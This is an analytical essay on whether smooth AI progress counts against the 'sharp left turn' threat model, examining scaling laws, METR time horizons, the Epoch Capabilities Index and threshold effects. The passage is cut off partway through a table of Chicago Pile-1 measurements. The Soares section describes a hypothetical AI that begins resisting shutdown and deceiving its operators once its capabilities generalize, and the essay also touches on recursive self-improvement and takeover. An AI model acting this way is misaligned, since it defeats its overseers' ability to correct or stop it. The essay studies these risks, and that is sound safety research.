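# Smooth AI progress as evidence against a sharp left turn

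## The sharp left turn and the objection from smooth progress

The sharp left turn is a predicted event in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system's capabilities generalize to many domains beyond its training, while its alignment, which had held up until then, fails. Alignment is the degree to which a system's aims and conduct match what its developers intend. Nate Soares, who is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, named the event in 2022. He and the institute's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, have since written *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone.

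Many people who also worry about advanced AI reject the idea of a sharp left turn. They hold the gradual view, which is that AI abilities will keep growing without a large break from trend, so what researchers learn from weaker systems will carry over to stronger ones. They point to years of regular improvement as evidence. How much that record counts against a sharp left turn depends on what Soares predicted and on what the record measures.

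### Soares's argument

In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares guesses that some team will at some point have a system that generalizes so well outside its training that it masters fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, and can threaten the whole world more or less alone. The team would not need to train it for its most dangerous feats, just as humans reached the moon without having evolved specifically to build rockets.

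Soares expects abilities to spread like this because he believes good thinking is much the same everywhere. A system learning to play a strategy game and a system learning to debug programs both do better if they form accurate beliefs and notice when a plan is failing. He compares this common structure to arithmetic, in which a few simple laws explain countless separate facts about sharing out bags of apples. He says that good capabilities form something like an attractor well. Many different kinds of training, pushed far enough, lead to general skill in thinking, much as a marble released anywhere on the side of a bowl ends up at the bottom.

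The well pulls systems towards skills such as planning, but it doesn't determine their aims. Planning is as useful for curing diseases as for covering the planet in paperclips. Soares sees no comparably strong well that would pull a system's aims towards the ones its developers intended.

The argument so far is consistent with alignment staying the same while abilities grow, but Soares expects that growth to break alignment. Staying switched on is the standard example of something useful for almost any goal. On his account, training a weak system to accept shutdown gives it something closer to a reflex than a settled aim. A far more capable system can recognize that this reflex interferes with its other goals, and it then overrides the reflex.

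His illustration is an invented company, OpenMind, whose staff train systems in video games and simulations. The systems pursue objectives that the operators state in English, let designated characters remove them from the game, don't strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft, and answer moral questions as well as they answer other questions. The staff conclude that alignment was easy. Then the system goes through the sharp left turn. Its training against wishful thinking carries over to the new domains, because accurate beliefs are useful there too. Its training to accept shutdown does not carry over, and the system starts to resist shutdown and to deceive the operators where deception helps. The good behavior in the games was real, but it was poor evidence about behavior after the turn.

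Soares has in mind intelligence general enough to be dangerous. He says in a note that he does not mean recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design and the improved version then improves it further. He allows that this is one way to take a sharp left turn, but he thinks it is unnecessary because humans far outstrip other animals without being able to redesign their own minds. Evidence about how much AI speeds up AI research therefore does not settle whether he is right.

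Soares gives stronger reasons to expect that abilities would spread without aims following than to expect that this would happen quickly. He writes of capabilities leaping forward and of rapid improvement, but his image of a well does not establish how fast a system would slide into it, and he says he is summarizing his view of the turn rather than arguing for it. He also reports an early form of the objection from smooth progress. Some people tell him that before a small team could build a world-threatening AI, a larger body such as a state would already have a slightly worse one and would use it to stop any single system from taking control of the future. He replies by pointing to the abrupt effect humans had on other animals, and does not take the exchange further.

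A reader who commented under the post questioned the attractor well itself. Even if accurate thinking and the coherent pursuit of goals each have a simple structure, the reader asked, why should a system acquire both at about the same time? The reader drew a parallel with physics, where matter and energy are fundamentally the same thing, yet people who learned to harness enormous amounts of energy did not learn to create matter in bulk, because the constants are so unfavorable. Soares's sketch does not rule out a similar gap between scientific skill and goal-guarding. If there is one, an AI could be superhuman at biology for some time before it had any tendency to resist its operators.

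### Loss, scaling laws, benchmarks and discontinuities

People who say AI progress has been smooth may be referring to quite different measurements, and the measurement with the smoothest curves is the furthest from what Soares was talking about.

Loss is the error that developers train a model to reduce. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. If it gives probability *p* to the piece that actually comes next, its loss on that piece is −ln *p*, which is about 1.39 when *p* is one quarter and 0.69 when *p* is one half, and exactly zero when *p* is 1. Developers average this over a large body of text to measure how badly the model predicts.

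A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss, or some other score, to model size, data or computing power. A common form is

L = E + A / C^α

where L is the loss, C is the computing power that goes into training, E is a floor that extra computing power does not lower, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to the models they already have. Suppose, for illustration, that α is 0.05. Every tenfold increase in C then shrinks the part of the loss above the floor by about 11 percent. A developer with a good fit can estimate the loss of a large model before paying to train it. The formula has no term for what the model will be able to do with its better predictions.

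A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, with a rule for scoring them. Benchmarks measure capabilities more directly than loss does, but only for the tasks they include. A capability curve plots benchmark scores against time or computing power.

To say that such a curve has broken, one needs a way to size a break. The definition in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of past technologies that its researchers undertook in order to learn what to expect of AI, counts as a discontinuity any abrupt progress far above what extrapolation would have predicted, and expresses its size in years. The calculation takes the gain since the last data point, divides it by the past yearly rate, and subtracts the years that went by:

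size = (new value − last value) / past rate − years elapsed

In the worked example, a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new development takes it to 800. At the earlier rate, the gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything above that large. It calls a discontinuity robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to establish that the new point departs from it.

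Nuclear weapons were a jump of about 7,000 years of progress, at the earlier rate, in energy released per weight of explosive. The ratings of the best chess programs show no jump of more than ten years between 1984 and 2018. Image recognition also showed no jump of that size when AlexNet, a neural network, entered the field's main competition in 2012, although the researchers had only two years of earlier results to compare it with.

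The size of a jump also depends on which past trend the researcher draws. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* leaves that largely to judgment, with straight lines and exponentials as the usual choices. The SS *Great Eastern*, an enormous civilian steamship, represents a jump of around 400 years against an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years against a hyperbolic trend, which steepens faster than any exponential. Two people can likewise disagree about whether the same AI benchmark results show a discontinuity because they fitted different curves to the earlier points.

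A further limit matters more for the sharp left turn. A quantity that goes from zero to something has no earlier trend, so the first step is infinitely large by this measure, and AI Impacts sets such cases aside. An ability that no previous system had to any degree would be one of them. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the breadth of human ability) argues that this is not much of a worry, because a new ability that mattered would also push up some broader measure with a history, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. That seems right for abilities that people put to use as soon as they appear, but it is less convincing for one that stays hidden until a system has occasion to use it.

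The same researchers side with the critics on the general question, with reservations. They find large jumps rare across technologies and are not convinced by any of the arguments for expecting one around AGI, but they consider the matter open. The historical survey loosely fits that judgment. Twelve of its 38 trends, about a third, contained at least one large and robust jump. The researchers treat that share as at most an upper bound because they had picked trends that looked likely to contain one. On these figures, a break in AI progress would be unusual but not unheard of.

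### Which parts of the prediction a curve could test

Soares presents the turn as a single event. In *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1*, Victoria Krakovna (under her forum name, Vika), Varma and colleagues (2022) split it into claims that could be true or false independently. They put generalization at the center because nobody is going to train a system directly to disempower humanity, so a system that is good at it must have got that skill from training for something else.

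| Claim | What it asserts | Could a capability curve test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Far generalization | A system performs well in many new domains without any tuning for them | Partly, if the benchmark tasks really differ from the training |
| Simultaneous generalization (optional) | Abilities in different domains spread at the same time | Yes, by comparing curves across domains |
| Discrete transition (optional) | The spread comes in a sudden phase change | Yes, directly |
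| Alignment failure | Techniques that worked on earlier systems stop working during the transition | No; this takes tests of conduct |
| No intervention | Humans cannot prevent the transition or align the system through it | Only as regards speed |

Smooth capability curves bear most directly on the claim of a discrete transition, which Vika and colleagues mark as optional because it makes the threat worse but is not necessary for it. AI Alignment Forum's *Sharp Left Turn* also gives a short definition that leaves out speed: capabilities generalize across many domains as an AI trains, but the alignment that held at earlier stages does not. Proof that every future capability curve will be smooth would therefore refute Soares's talk of a leap but not most of the rest of the argument.

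Intervention could fail in two ways. People might miss the transition because it is too fast or because they aren't paying attention. Smooth progress makes it less likely that the transition will be too fast to notice. But people might also see what is happening and still fail to solve the alignment problem in time, and that could happen over several years of steady, on-trend improvement.

Capability curves do not measure whether alignment techniques are failing. A mathematics benchmark, for example, measures whether a system can solve the problems, not whether it is willing to accept correction. Tests of behavior do exist, but Soares discounts good results on them because he expects systems to keep improving on such tests before the turn.

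### The objection

Clara Collier gave the objection its clearest recent form in September 2025, when she reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book for the magazine *Asterisk*. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, was writing about the book's case for near-certain extinction and not about the 2022 post line by line. But she sees the same assumption under both: that future systems will differ so much from present ones that present research cannot prepare anyone for them. Her reasoning comes to this:

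1. AI progress over the past few years has been fast, but it has followed fairly predictable scaling laws.
2. Progress will probably continue in this manner, with each generation of systems retaining a good deal in common with the one before.
3. If it does, people will have more than one attempt at aligning powerful AI, because they can fail on weaker systems and learn from the failures.
4. The argument for near-certain doom requires that there be only one attempt, made without useful experience, and so it requires a radical discontinuity between the dangerous system and its predecessors.
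5. The book hardly argues for such a discontinuity.
6. Its conclusion that doom is nearly certain is therefore unsupported.

Only the opening premise describes what has already happened. Collier supports it by citing Yudkowsky's old prediction that AI would spend almost no time between the intellectual level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, when she says it has now spent plenty of time there. The failed prediction is fair evidence against his view of how fast machines would move through the human range, but it has little bearing on whether an AI's aims generalize along with its abilities.

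The assumption that progress will continue in the same manner is an extrapolation, which Collier presents as what most people in the field expect. Her review makes little effort to prove it, and she later wrote, in a comment on a reply to the review, that she had deliberately not set out to defend gradualism. She argues that people *might* be fine because progress will be gradual, and that a book claiming certainty has to address that possibility. She would accept that the chance of catastrophe is unacceptably high. Her objection is therefore to the certainty of the prediction, and it has little force against someone who puts the chance of a sharp left turn at, say, one in five.

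Collier also withdrew a claim from an earlier version of the review, that everything else in the book rested on an intelligence explosion, the runaway form of recursive self-improvement. She now agrees that this was inaccurate, but stands by the weaker claim that the book's scenario makes no sense without a "pretty radical discontinuity" between the first AGI and the systems before it. Yudkowsky had responded to the earlier version by denying that his arguments depend on fast takeoff, a rapid rise from below human level to above it on most intellectual tasks. Collier disagrees with him about what his argument requires.

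AI Impacts measures a discontinuity by its distance from a trend line, while Collier's phrase describes a system so unlike its predecessors that studying them was no help. Either could happen without the other. A model might land exactly where the scaling law predicted and still be the first one able to see through its developers' safeguards, or it might jump ten years ahead on a benchmark and respond to the old alignment methods just as well as before. Scaling laws are evidence about distance from trend. To conclude that lessons will carry over, the critic also needs the premise that systems close together on the curve are alike in the respects that matter for alignment. That premise is plausible for small steps, but no scaling law establishes it.

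Collier also objects that Yudkowsky and Soares use evidence inconsistently, and this objection does not depend on any forecast. She says the best argument that extraordinarily advanced AI is possible is that fairly advanced AI already exists and keeps getting better. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on that record, and they draw on present systems again when they argue that AI trained by current methods will have strange aims. But when the same record looks reassuring, they hold that studying it can teach us almost nothing about superintelligence. There may be a principled way to do this, but it requires explaining which features of present systems should persist and which should not, and Collier found no such explanation in the book.

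Proponents have two main answers. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book's online supplement, under the heading *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, that smooth progress so far is weak evidence because AI has not yet reached the generality threshold, the level of general ability at which they expect things to change. They say nobody knows where that threshold is. Max Harms argues in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that the danger requires no jump, because even after a decade of gradual progress, the work on weaker systems could be relevant but still not enough for a superintelligence.

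## What the capability curves measure and how smooth they are

Collier's first premise rests on scaling laws, which mostly describe loss. Many people who call AI progress smooth mean broader measures, usually METR's time horizon or the Epoch Capabilities Index, which both pool results from many tasks. Scores on single benchmarks are much less regular, and some have risen sharply within months.

### Loss

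The scaling law L = E + A / C^α describes a curve, but on suitable axes it becomes a straight line. Subtract the floor E from the loss L and take logarithms of both sides:

log(L − E) = log A − α log C

A sets the height of the line, and α sets how steeply it falls as the computing power C grows. A researcher can predict the loss of a big model by fitting a straight line to the results of a few small ones and extending it.

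*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) uses a version that has no floor and fits the height and slope separately for each family of models, meaning models of different sizes that a developer trained in the same way. Another family may get more out of the same computing power, so a scaling law holds for one way of building models, and a better way can shift the whole line.

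The best-known successful prediction was for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how researchers fitted a formula of this kind to much smaller models, each trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, they used the formula to predict its final loss on some of OpenAI's own code, which they had kept out of the training data. The prediction was very accurate, and the test was fair because they made the prediction before anyone could know the result.

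The newest loss figures are less smooth. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published measurements going back to GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports them as log-perplexity, another name for loss. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and OpenAI's latest models are below 0.8. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, plotted the figures by release date and found that they fit two straight lines with a bend in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the bend and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, 7.1 times as fast.

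On the steeper line, the loss falls by about 0.117 in nine months, which would have taken a little over five years at the old rate. By AI Impacts' formula, that is around four and a half years ahead of trend, well short of the ten years that count as a moderate discontinuity.

The scaling law relates loss to computing power, not to dates, so the bend does not refute it. Loss can fall faster per year because a developer spends more or finds better methods. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI mainly credits long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly the automation of its research. But the critics' argument requires progress to be smooth over time, because people need time to learn from weaker systems. The time between one level of loss and the next can shrink from years to months even if the scaling law holds perfectly.

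### METR's time horizon

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon, as METR defines it, is the length of the tasks the model completes at a given success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks time horizons at success rates of 50 and 80 percent.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, explain how METR calculates time horizons. The version they studied has 228 software tasks, from looking up a fact to training a classifier, and a program scores each answer. Professional software engineers make timed attempts at the tasks, typically about four per task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29 percent of the tasks, METR could not get usable times and relied on an expert's estimate.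 Each AI then attempts each task around eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and how long it takes does not affect its score.

METR then fits a curve for each AI:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = a − b log₂ t

Here p is the chance that the AI succeeds at a task that takes a person t minutes. The constant a reflects how able the AI is, and b how quickly its success falls off as tasks get longer. At a success rate of 50 percent the left side is zero, so log₂ t equals a / b at the 50 percent horizon. For an invented model with a = 3.6 and b = 0.6, log₂ t is 6, which gives a 50 percent horizon of 64 minutes. The same model's 80 percent horizon is only about 13 minutes, so how impressive it sounds depends heavily on which figure someone quotes.

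Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists METR's estimates for successive models:

| Model | Release | 50 percent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

METR plots these on a logarithmic axis, where going from one minute to two takes up as much space as going from eight hours to sixteen. The points lie roughly on a straight line. On this axis, a straight line means exponential growth, with the horizon doubling at regular intervals. At one doubling every four months, a horizon of 12 hours becomes 96 hours in a year, and the last doubling adds more than all the growth before it.

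Yudkowsky and Soares write in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that exponential growth is not very comforting. Bacteria that double every hour take a day or two to become visible, and a few hours later they cover the whole dish. A straight line on METR's chart makes the next point easier to predict, but there may still be little time to react.

The trend has also steepened. METR first estimated that horizons doubled about every seven months, or grew roughly 3.3-fold a year. The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* puts growth since 2024 at about tenfold a year on METR's revised tasks. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, calculated doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

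Greenblatt had thought a much larger jump was possible. Developers were greatly scaling up reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards its successes, and he saw a reasonable case that horizons would reach eight hours by August 2025. Horizons did not get that long, and progress was somewhat faster than before but had no very large jumps, even though several training runs were much bigger than GPT-4's. This is good evidence for the gradual view, because developers had changed both the scale and the method of training.

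For the strongest models, the chart cannot show whether capabilities stayed on trend or jumped far above it, because either could have produced much the same result. METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had in May 2026, when its estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was "at least 16 hours". To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it can do. But METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that the tasks behind the original horizons mostly took people eight hours or less. Opus 4.6 already solved some of the hardest ones, and Lee notes that its estimated horizon of 12 hours had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

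The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI systems. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the difficulty for AI systems directly and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. When they plotted estimates of ability without converting them into human time, the result looked almost identical to METR's chart after rescaling, so the trend is not an artifact of the units. They warn, though, that nothing guarantees the same relation for longer tasks, where the generality threshold might be.

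METR has since added tasks that take people far longer and some that are more open-ended. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the update, and *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) relays MIT Technology Review's account of it. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse on work that requires judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

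The original tasks left out most of what makes such work difficult. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin stresses that a program has to be able to score every answer and that no task involves interacting with other agents. He also objects that the sample of people whose times METR used was small and biased. He concludes that the graph is almost no evidence about whether AI will soon transform the world. That seems too strong to me when it comes to smoothness, since unrealistic tasks can still show whether progress on them was gradual.

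Results from real work lag well behind the benchmark. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, completed 46 percent of its two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026, up from 23 percent in March. Yet in February METR had already estimated that Opus 4.6 had even odds of completing 12-hour tasks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such company data that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is growing. If he is right, critics of the sharp left turn can point to a slower curve. That curve is rough, though, because OpenAI's staff may have changed which tasks they give agents as the models improved.

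### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, takes a different approach to pooling. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks by item response theory, the statistics that examiners use to compare students who sat different tests. Epoch AI spells out the formula for a companion index of mathematics benchmarks:

p = σ( a (θ − b) )

Here p is the chance that a model answers a question correctly, θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is one half. The researchers estimate these values together from a large table of results. Results from models that took both an easy and a hard test link the two tests, so a model from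 2022 and one from 2026 can share a scale even if no single test suits both.

The units have no everyday meaning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, but nobody can translate that 20-point difference into hours of work. Nguyen and Fithian point out that this is the tradeoff for being able to combine so many benchmarks.

The index has risen steadily, but at two speeds. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which used data to December 2025, found that the best score grew by around 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 percent faster than before. Later figures are similar. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian report on OpenAI's research update, gives Epoch AI's estimate as 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

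Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined the change in speed more closely, using four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon on a log scale, the mathematics index, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. To test how well each curve forecast progress, they fitted it to the early data, checked its predictions for the following months, then added the next data point and repeated the process.

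Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. Two separate straight lines forecast these best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and recent training has not focused on conditions like those. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a break in the trend.

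So the best description of the smooth record contains a jump. But Epoch AI adds that several curves without a jump forecast nearly as well, because a curve that bends gradually upward passes close to the same points. After a surprising result, a researcher can therefore choose a steeper or more flexible curve that passes through it, and the result no longer looks surprising.

Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar complaint in their supplement. The victory of AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, over the Go champion Lee Sedol was something of a shock, although researchers could later plot how Go programs had been improving in the background. The complaint is fair against a trend drawn after the event, but it has less force against a forecast like the one for GPT-4's loss, or a test like Epoch AI's, in which the curve has to predict results that were not used to fit it.

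The measured trend depends as much on which models are included as on which curve is used. In an 11-week investigation at Anthropic, METR found that Anthropic's own version of the ECI had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the figures. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the public models alone could also fit a single jump at Claude Mythos with an otherwise unchanged pace. He thinks including the models that Anthropic had kept internal rules this out. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

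### Single benchmarks and the effect of averaging

Single benchmarks are far more erratic. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzle environments, all of which humans can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI system scored 0.50 percent. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 percent in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 percent in September. Astra got that score with the foundation's standard harness, the software that presents the puzzles and passes on the model's moves, and the foundation treats that score as the one comparable across models. On the same day, switching to a harness that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context raised Astra's score by 37 points, to 99.9 percent.

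FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. In July 2025 the best score was about 5 percent, and in September 2026 Astra scored 97.6 percent, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two scores come from different versions of the test, because Epoch AI replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43 in June 2026, as part of an update that addressed errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. If the same share of the original Tier 4 problems were faulty and no model could have got those right, the early score would have been about 9 percent of the sound problems, so the corrections explain very little of the rise.

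The UK's AI Security Institute found in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that two 2026 models did better on its cybersecurity tasks than expected from the earlier trend.

Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives an older example of such an abrupt rise. Someone in 2013 with a chart of speech recognition scores could perhaps have estimated the scores for 2015, but the chart would not have shown that reading comprehension would rise sharply after 2016.

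Pooled measures look smoother than this because each task counts for so little. If an index averages 200 tasks and a new model succeeds at one that every earlier model failed, the index rises by half a percentage point. If models first succeed at other tasks at scattered times over the following years, the index climbs steadily even though progress on each task was a jump.

METR's data partly fit this picture. In 83 percent of cases where an AI attempted the same task several times, it either always succeeded or always failed. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that this figure would have been about 60 percent if the attempts were independent and the usual curve were right. On tasks as long as its 50 percent time horizon, a model therefore tends to succeed reliably at some and fail reliably at others, rather than having even odds on each.

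OpenAI's research agents are similarly uneven, which a single average success rate would not show. They succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, 35 percent at launching them, and 25 percent at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

However, averaging hides jumps only when they are scattered. If a model became much better at most tasks at once, the average would jump too. A pooled index is therefore useful for detecting what Vika and colleagues call simultaneous generalization, but poor at detecting a leap in one dangerous specialty.

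Some evidence suggests that models' abilities improve together. Ruan and colleagues compared 77 models from 21 families on standard benchmarks and found that one underlying factor, which they interpret as general capability, accounted for nearly 80 percent of the variation in scores. Three factors accounted for about 97 percent. The benchmarks were fairly simple tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming, so the result doesn't show that skill at deceiving an operator, for example, would follow the same factor.

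### Whether loss predicts task scores

If loss reliably predicted what a model could do, the critics could use the accuracy of scaling laws to make up for the unevenness of benchmarks. Researchers have tried to establish such a link. Since a score cannot go below 0 or above 1, they usually assume an S-shaped curve:

σ⁻¹(score) = β log C + k

The function σ⁻¹ stretches the range from 0 to 1 over the whole number line. C is again training compute, and β and k are constants that researchers fit for each task and family of models. On this account, a score that stays flat for a long time and then rises sharply may still follow a regular curve.

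OpenAI's GPT-4 report also describes successfully predicting how often GPT-4 would solve a selection of programming problems. Ruan and colleagues based their predictions on general ability, estimated from simple benchmarks, instead of computing power. This let them put models from different developers on one curve. Using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, they predicted how well GPT-4 would do at tasks where it had to act as an agent. They also used small models alone to predict several emergent abilities, which are abilities whose test scores stay near chance in smaller models and rise steeply in larger ones.

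Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed existing data on many tasks in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* and found predictable scaling in only 39 percent of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the shape of the curve. The earlier successes still show that researchers can predict performance on some tasks well, but researchers can't assume that a new task will be one of them.

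OpenAI's own models are a more recent counterexample. On Cotra and Denain's fitted line, loss fell by less than 0.1 between 2022 and early 2026, and about 0.08 of that came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Loss can therefore have fallen very little in the nearly three years after GPT-4, yet the time horizon of OpenAI's best model rose from 4 minutes to about 6 hours with GPT-5.2, by Lee's figures. Much of the gain must have come from something that loss does not measure. One candidate is chain-of-thought, in which a model reasons in writing before it answers. This makes models more capable without lowering their loss, which OpenAI acknowledges as a weakness of the metric, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026).

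Pachocki nevertheless considers loss the best guide to where AI is heading, and he links particular loss levels to particular abilities. After OpenAI moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76, it began to get answers to open mathematics problems it had been giving its models. He expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.7. But he writes that it was "not at all clear a priori" that the earlier abilities would appear where they did, and OpenAI does not know what the next ones will be. A developer can thus know roughly when its models will reach a certain loss and still be surprised by what they can do then.

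### Which measurements can support the objection

Collier appeals to scaling laws, but the pooled measures would be better evidence for her argument. They measure capabilities, they cover several years, and Epoch AI has tested their trends as forecasts. They support the claim that AI has improved on tasks that a program can score without making any very large, general leap, but not that the pace has been constant. Someone who extrapolated the ECI in early 2024 would have underestimated the next two years of progress by nearly half.

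That is still useful evidence against many abilities jumping at once at the levels AI has reached so far. It is much weaker evidence about abilities that only a few tasks test, or that no benchmark tests because no program can score them. Such an ability could appear suddenly and barely move the index.

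## How gradual improvement can produce an abrupt change

Yudkowsky and Soares grant that AI progress looks smooth from some points of view, but they argue in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that smooth progress can still have abrupt results. They call this a threshold effect, in which a small, continuous change in an underlying quantity causes a large change in the outcome.

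A threshold effect can arise when a task succeeds only if many steps all go right, when a process feeds on its own output, or when a neural network's internal structure changes while its average loss barely moves. How much any of these supports the case for a sharp left turn depends on how quickly the change happens and whether anyone could have predicted it.

### Tasks with many steps

Suppose a task has 20 steps and a single mistake ruins it. If an AI gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, it completes the task with probability p^20.

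| Success rate per step | Success rate on the 20-step task | Steps it can complete half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 1 percent | 3 |
| 90 percent | 12 percent | 7 |
| 95 percent | 36 percent | 14 |
| 99 percent | 82 percent | 69 |

An AI that improves from 80 to 99 percent success on each step goes from almost never completing the task to usually completing it. Someone who tested only the whole task would see very little progress until the error rate per step was already low.

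The last column comes from a formula that Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

When an AI's accuracy on each step is close to 100 percent, halving its error rate roughly doubles the number of steps it can complete at a given overall success rate. For example, a model that improves from 99 to 99.5 percent per step can complete tasks about twice as long. METR's time horizon could therefore keep doubling even as the gains on single steps shrink.

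The formula assumes that p stays the same throughout the task and that the AI never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested real models on a task that needed neither outside knowledge nor planning. They gave each model a list that paired common words with numbers, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Most models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, partly because the models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones.

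Reasoning models did not have that problem. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four steps in a single turn. Its reasoning version, R1, completed more than 100, and GPT-5 completed more than 2,100. A new method can thus lengthen the tasks an AI can do far more abruptly than a gradual rise in p would.

When p does rise gradually, the change in the outcome is steep but still takes time. If the error rate per step, ε, is small, the chance of success on a task of n steps is about e^(−nε). Going from 10 to 90 percent success then requires cutting the error rate about 22-fold, or roughly four and a half halvings, however long the task is. If error rates halved every four months, the rise would take about a year and a half. That could surprise someone who looks once a year, but developers would have some warning if they kept testing the dangerous task or its steps.

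### Chain reactions and Chicago Pile-1

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate threshold effects with nuclear fission, where the outcome depends much more sharply on the underlying quantity. A neutron splits a uranium atom, which releases more neutrons, and some of those split further atoms. The multiplication factor k is the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in this one. While k is below 1, a chain that starts with one neutron has on average

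1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 / (1 − k)

members. That makes 2 members when k is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9, and 1,000 when it is 0.999. Once k reaches 1, the sum has no limit. Adding a little uranium moves k smoothly from just below 1 to just above it, and no individual neutron behaves any differently, but the reaction now grows until something stops it.

The obvious counterpart in AI is recursive self-improvement. The extra progress would die away as long as each improvement led to a smaller one, but it would keep growing once each led to a larger one. A chart of progress up to that point might look quite ordinary.

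The physicists who built the first reactor, however, were not taken by surprise. Enrico Fermi's team assembled Chicago Pile-1 in a squash court in the autumn of 1942 by stacking layers of graphite and uranium. They left an indium foil near the center every night and measured its radioactivity the next morning, which showed how many neutrons the pile was producing. Fermi (1952), in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, lists the results:

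| Layers | Activity of the foil, A (counts per minute) | R²/A |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 |
| 29 | 221 | 229 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 |
| 47 | 1,940 | 52 |
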